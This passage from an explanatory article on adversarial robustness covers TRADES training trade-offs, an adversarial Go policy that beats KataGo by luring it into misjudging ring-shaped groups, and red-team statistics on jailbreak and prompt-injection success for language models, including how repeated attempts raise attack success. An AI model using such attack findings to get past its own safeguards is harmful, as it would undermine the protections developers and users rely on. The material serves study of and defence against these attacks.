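The result concerns average scores, not error rates. Halving all of a model's weights would halve its average score without changing any of its answers. The shrinking gap that Raghunathan and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 looks like the later stage of the ε = 0.8 column, but their data don't show whether the gap would reach zero.

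### Choosing between clean and robust accuracy

Developers who have to accept some loss can choose how much. TRADES, the training method of Zhang and colleagues, makes this choice explicit by splitting the training loss in two:

average of [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · maximum over x′ within ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The first term measures how well the network labels the clean input. The second measures how far an attacker can move the network's prediction away from its prediction on the clean input. The two terms stand in for clean error and boundary error, which add up to attacked error. The factor 1/λ weights the second term.

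To compute the second term, TRADES adds a little random noise to the input before it starts projected gradient descent. Without the noise, the two predictions being compared would be identical and the gradient would be zero, so the attack would have no direction to follow. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

Zhang and colleagues varied 1/λ for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031:

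| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As robustness increases, each further point of robust accuracy requires a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, whereas raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 6.0. On MNIST, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only about 0.3 points and raises robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 by 4.6.

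Which setting is best depends on how often attacks occur. If a share q of inputs is attacked and all mistakes are equally costly, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

Based on the CIFAR-10 figures, raising the setting from 0.1 to 1 reduces total errors only if more than about 19% of inputs are attacked, and raising it from 1 to 5 does so only above about 47%. Few systems are attacked that often, so the more robust settings mainly make sense where a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

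### Attempts to narrow the loss

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares methods under the same attack, AutoAttack. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, contains an older copy of its CIFAR-10 table, which includes papers from 2022. The copy lists a self-trained network from 2019 with 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy. The self-trained TRADES network above has almost the same clean accuracy, so its 63.1% robust accuracy probably overstates its resistance to stronger attacks.

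The entries near it in the table had almost the same robust accuracy, from 59.6% to 60.3%, but their clean accuracy ranged from 86.7% to 89.5%. Robust accuracy therefore doesn't determine clean accuracy, and some of the loss in clean accuracy depends on the training method and the extra data. The network with the lowest clean accuracy in this group had trained on 10 million synthetic images.

Standard remedies for overfitting can recover some of the accuracy lost in adversarial training. Dropout does little to protect ordinary networks from attack, but Yang and colleagues found that adding it to adversarial training on SVHN raised clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack fell from 25.7 points to 6.5. On CIFAR-10, adding dropout to adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.2% but slightly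 lowered robust accuracy, while adding it to TRADES improved both.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, suggest that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by using strong attacks on images that add little robustness. They selected the CIFAR-10 training images that a network classified correctly but that an attacker could get misclassified with a tenth of the normal perturbation budget. When they reduced the training attack on these images to that tenth, clean accuracy improved and robust accuracy hardly changed. Weakening the attack on the other images greatly reduced robustness. One plausible reason is that images so close to the decision boundary remain easy to attack at the full budget even after training, so training on strong attacks against them distorts the boundary and adds little robustness.

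Besides using the weaker attack, Wang and colleagues make two randomly varied copies of each image, attack both and blend the results. They then train the network so that its prediction on the blended image matches its predictions on the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions. They report a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than four standard methods and 14 more recent ones on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small version of ImageNet.

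They also prove that, for the artificial task of Schmidt and colleagues, a related method can close the gap between standard and robust generalisation with on the order of √d unlabelled examples. The proof assumes new, independent examples, but methods of this kind usually use altered copies of the training images. These copies contain less new information, so the theorem doesn't show that the practical method can eliminate the loss of accuracy.

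## Accurate language models and Go programs under attack

Go programs and language models have no simple training set, and attacks on them have no pixel budget. A Go opponent can make any legal move, and a user can type anything into a language model. The nearest equivalent of clean error is the failure rate against ordinary opponents or users, and that of attacked error is the failure rate against someone who searches for weaknesses.

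### An opponent trained against KataGo

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns mainly by playing against itself (self-play). Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search, measured in "visits" per move, then explores possible continuations. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, as The Korea Times reported in *Humans strike back* (2026). He said he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with that head start.

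Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary could query KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than any human. More search lowered the adversary's win rate to 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, though these figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

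The adversary plays Go badly, and human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe until it is too late to save. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before it loses the group.

People can exploit the same weakness. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the study, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Shin played a later version of KataGo, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they show that a program's strength in ordinary play is a poor guide to its worst-case performance.

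### The same weakness in other programs

Separately trained Go programs share the weakness, which suggests that it is not an accident of one training run, although the moves that exploit it differ between programs. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Human players did much better with the strategy. Wang and colleagues report that people have used it to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

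David Wu, KataGo's main developer, recalled in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* that he had already found the same misjudgement in Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo in about 2020 or 2021. Variance between training runs is therefore unlikely to explain the misjudgement, though all these programs learned in much the same way. Some of the weaknesses an adversary exploits do depend on the stage of training. The adversary that beat the latest KataGo also did well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one.

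Wu suspected that the weakness came from convolutional networks, which pass information across the board step by step, but he called this unproven. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the idea in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) by training a Go program with a vision transformer instead. It reached professional strength, but an adversary adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so the weakness can occur without a convolutional network.

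### Defences and new adversaries

From December 2022, 0.08% of the self-play games in KataGo's training run started from positions with ring-shaped groups, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but newly trained adversaries beat KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also tried a more intensive defence, alternately training KataGo against an adversary and the adversary against KataGo for nine rounds. The table includes results from both studies and from *Beyond the Board*, which summarises the second.

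| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Newly trained adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Special starting positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Special starting positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special starting positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| Special starting positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | 65,536 | 42% |

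The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the later win rates aren't a simple measure of how good each defence was. The defences did make attacks require more computing power, but the adversary that won 42% of games had still used only 26% as much as the program it beat.

After each of the nine rounds, KataGo usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones, if it could search a little. It had overfitted to known attacks. Most of the new adversaries still used ring-shaped groups, with variations that Tseng and colleagues say make little difference to a human defender. One adversary exploited a separate weakness by getting KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. This adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

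### Overfitting to self-play or worst-case failure

KataGo generates new games throughout training and plays extremely well against opponents it has never met. It therefore shows no sign of overfitting in the sense of playing worse in new games than in training games of the same kind, although neither study measured this directly. It is more likely to have the dataset-wide overfitting that Galloway and colleagues described, with self-play games as the dataset.

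Wu gives an explanation of this kind. He wrote in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so KataGo gets too little data to learn the many forms they can take. In an earlier comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, he estimated that a simple rule for judging whether a group will survive would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training does little to push the network toward a better rule. He was over 70% confident that scarce data and the network's design together explain the weakness.

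Rare positions hardly affect average performance. If ring-shaped groups decide one ordinary game in 10,000 and KataGo loses every such game, its loss rate rises by 0.01 percentage points. But an opponent who can create such a position every time will always win.

Self-play can also produce misleading labels. KataGo learns to predict the winner from the results of its own games. If neither side has learned to attack a ring-shaped group, the group survives, and the result counts as evidence that it was safe. More games between the same two players would repeat the mistake. Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely cause, because an opponent that plays the same way does little to make a program explore.

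Testing KataGo on randomly sampled positions with ring-shaped groups could distinguish a lack of relevant training data from a purely worst-case failure. If KataGo misjudges many of them, it has failed to learn a whole class of positions. If it judges almost all of them correctly but an adversary can still find exceptions, the failure depends on the search for bad cases. Wu's tests favour a lack of training data as the explanation for the original KataGo. He edited many positions by hand and found that the large error appeared when he added the connection that closed the ring, but not when he made other changes.

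The evidence is less clear for the defended versions. In the nine-round defence, 18% of KataGo's training games were against an adversary, so its training included many ring-shaped groups, yet it still lost to new variations. But each adversary tends to repeat one kind of attack, so those games may have covered only a small part of what KataGo needed to learn. Training against a varied population of opponents, which Tseng and colleagues propose but did not try, would be a better test. If it greatly reduced the win rate of new adversaries, that would support the self-play explanation.

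### New phrasings and searched inputs

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests and to ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or document (prompt injection). If a model refuses the harmful requests in its training data but complies when an ordinary user phrases one differently, its safety training has failed to generalise. This is overfitting in the sense of a train-test gap on clean inputs. If the model refuses nearly all ordinary phrasings and fails only on inputs found by deliberately searching for failures, ordinary testing will show almost no gap.

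Researchers can compare the errors that attackers and ordinary users find by giving both groups the same number of attempts. If attackers find no more errors, they are finding the same ones that ordinary users would. If they find many more, the errors are concentrated in inputs that ordinary users rarely enter.

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025) tested AI agents that have to follow a company's policies, using both simulated users with no particular strategy and an attack system that planned around the policy. With the simulated users, better defences kept their advantage as the number of attempts grew. With the attack system, success rates rose steeply against every defence, and even the strongest failed more than 80% of the time after four attempts. A defence that looks good in ordinary use can therefore add little protection against a determined attacker. The paper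 does not measure a generalisation gap in safety training, because it does not compare training requests with new phrasings of them.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks that adapt to the model. In campaigns of 50,000 attempts, fixed attacks that disguised the wording of a request succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Adaptive attacks succeeded far more often. The low success rate of the fixed attacks could mean that safety training generalises well to unfamiliar wording, or that developers had already trained the models on similar disguises.

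### Whether larger models resist attack better

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of their experiments used classification tasks, such as recognising spam, where answers are clearly right or wrong. They counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the original text correctly.

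Without adversarial training, larger models were only sometimes more robust. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, although all the models in that family classified at least 98% of clean examples correctly.

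Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the success rate of attacks from over 90% to under 20%, and clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved. To reach a given level of robustness, larger models needed fewer training examples but more computing power. They also resisted attacks better when the attacker's text appeared in a slightly different place from the one used in training. When the change was greater, no model's robustness carried over reliably.

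For any fixed model size, attackers had the advantage. If the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker needed less than twice as much computing power as before to keep the same success rate. This advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. Their largest models are small by 2026 standards, and most had to choose between two labels, so the trend may not hold for large models that write free text.

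More recent models have also not improved steadily. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, the overall success rate of attacks fell from 5.76% for Opus 4.8 to 2.72% for Fable 5, then rose to 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Part of the rise came from Fable 5.1 refusing less often. It answered 76.4% of a matched set of adversarial prompts, compared with 56.1% for Fable 5. Under one adaptive attack, the failure rate was 8.75% for Fable 5.1 and 5.02% for Fable 5, but the rates were closer among answered prompts, at 12.1% and 9.7%. Under a persuasion-based attack, the difference remained even among answered prompts, so fewer refusals do not explain all of the rise.

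Comparisons between developers also suggest that capability is not enough to make a model resist attacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a benchmark that allowed up to 15 attempts. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against Mythos 5 in 2.6%. The rate was 5.9% for Sonnet 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable than its recent Opus and Mythos models. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 20.0%, was hardly better than its predecessor GPT-5.5, at 20.8%. These figures can't separate the effect of capability from that of training methods, which models from the same developer share.

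### One attempt and many

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Ordinary users would seldom notice a failure rate of 0.1%, but an attacker can exploit it by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

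The table compares this formula with prompt-injection results for four of Anthropic's models. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from the model's February 2026 system card, the developer's report on its safety tests. These figures are for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, without additional safeguards. The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures come from the 15-attempt benchmark. The tests differ, so the rows do not show a trend from one model to the next.

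| Model | One attempt | Many attempts, measured | Many attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% in 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 | 3.0% |

In every row, repeated attempts succeeded less often than the formula predicts, most likely because some situations are harder to attack than others. If 37% of the Opus 4.5 test cases resisted every attempt, and each attempt on the rest had a 7.46% chance of success, the overall rates would be 4.7% for one attempt, 34.0% for ten and 63.0% for a hundred. These are very close to the measured rates. Other mixtures of easy and hard cases would also fit, so this doesn't prove that any case is completely safe.

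Attempts may not be independent for other reasons too. An attacker who tries minor variations of one idea will tend to fail repeatedly for the same reason, which lowers the overall chance of success. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. A defender may also notice repeated attempts and block them.

The results also depend on what the model is doing. Attackers breached the Opus 4.6 agent in 57.1% of cases within 200 attempts, even with safeguards, but their success rate was 0% over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones users face, a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% would still be compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers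 don't choose scenarios at random, so even that limit may be too low.

Few developers publish enough to make this comparison. According to a VentureBeat survey of safety documents from spring 2026, Anthropic reported results for several numbers of attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta reported no results for repeated attempts. A one-attempt attack success rate of 4.7% could mean that the attack always works in 4.7% of cases and never works in the rest, so a hundred attempts would still succeed in only 4.7% of cases. It could also mean that each attempt has a 4.7% chance of working in every case, so at least one of a hundred independent attempts would succeed in more than 99% of cases.
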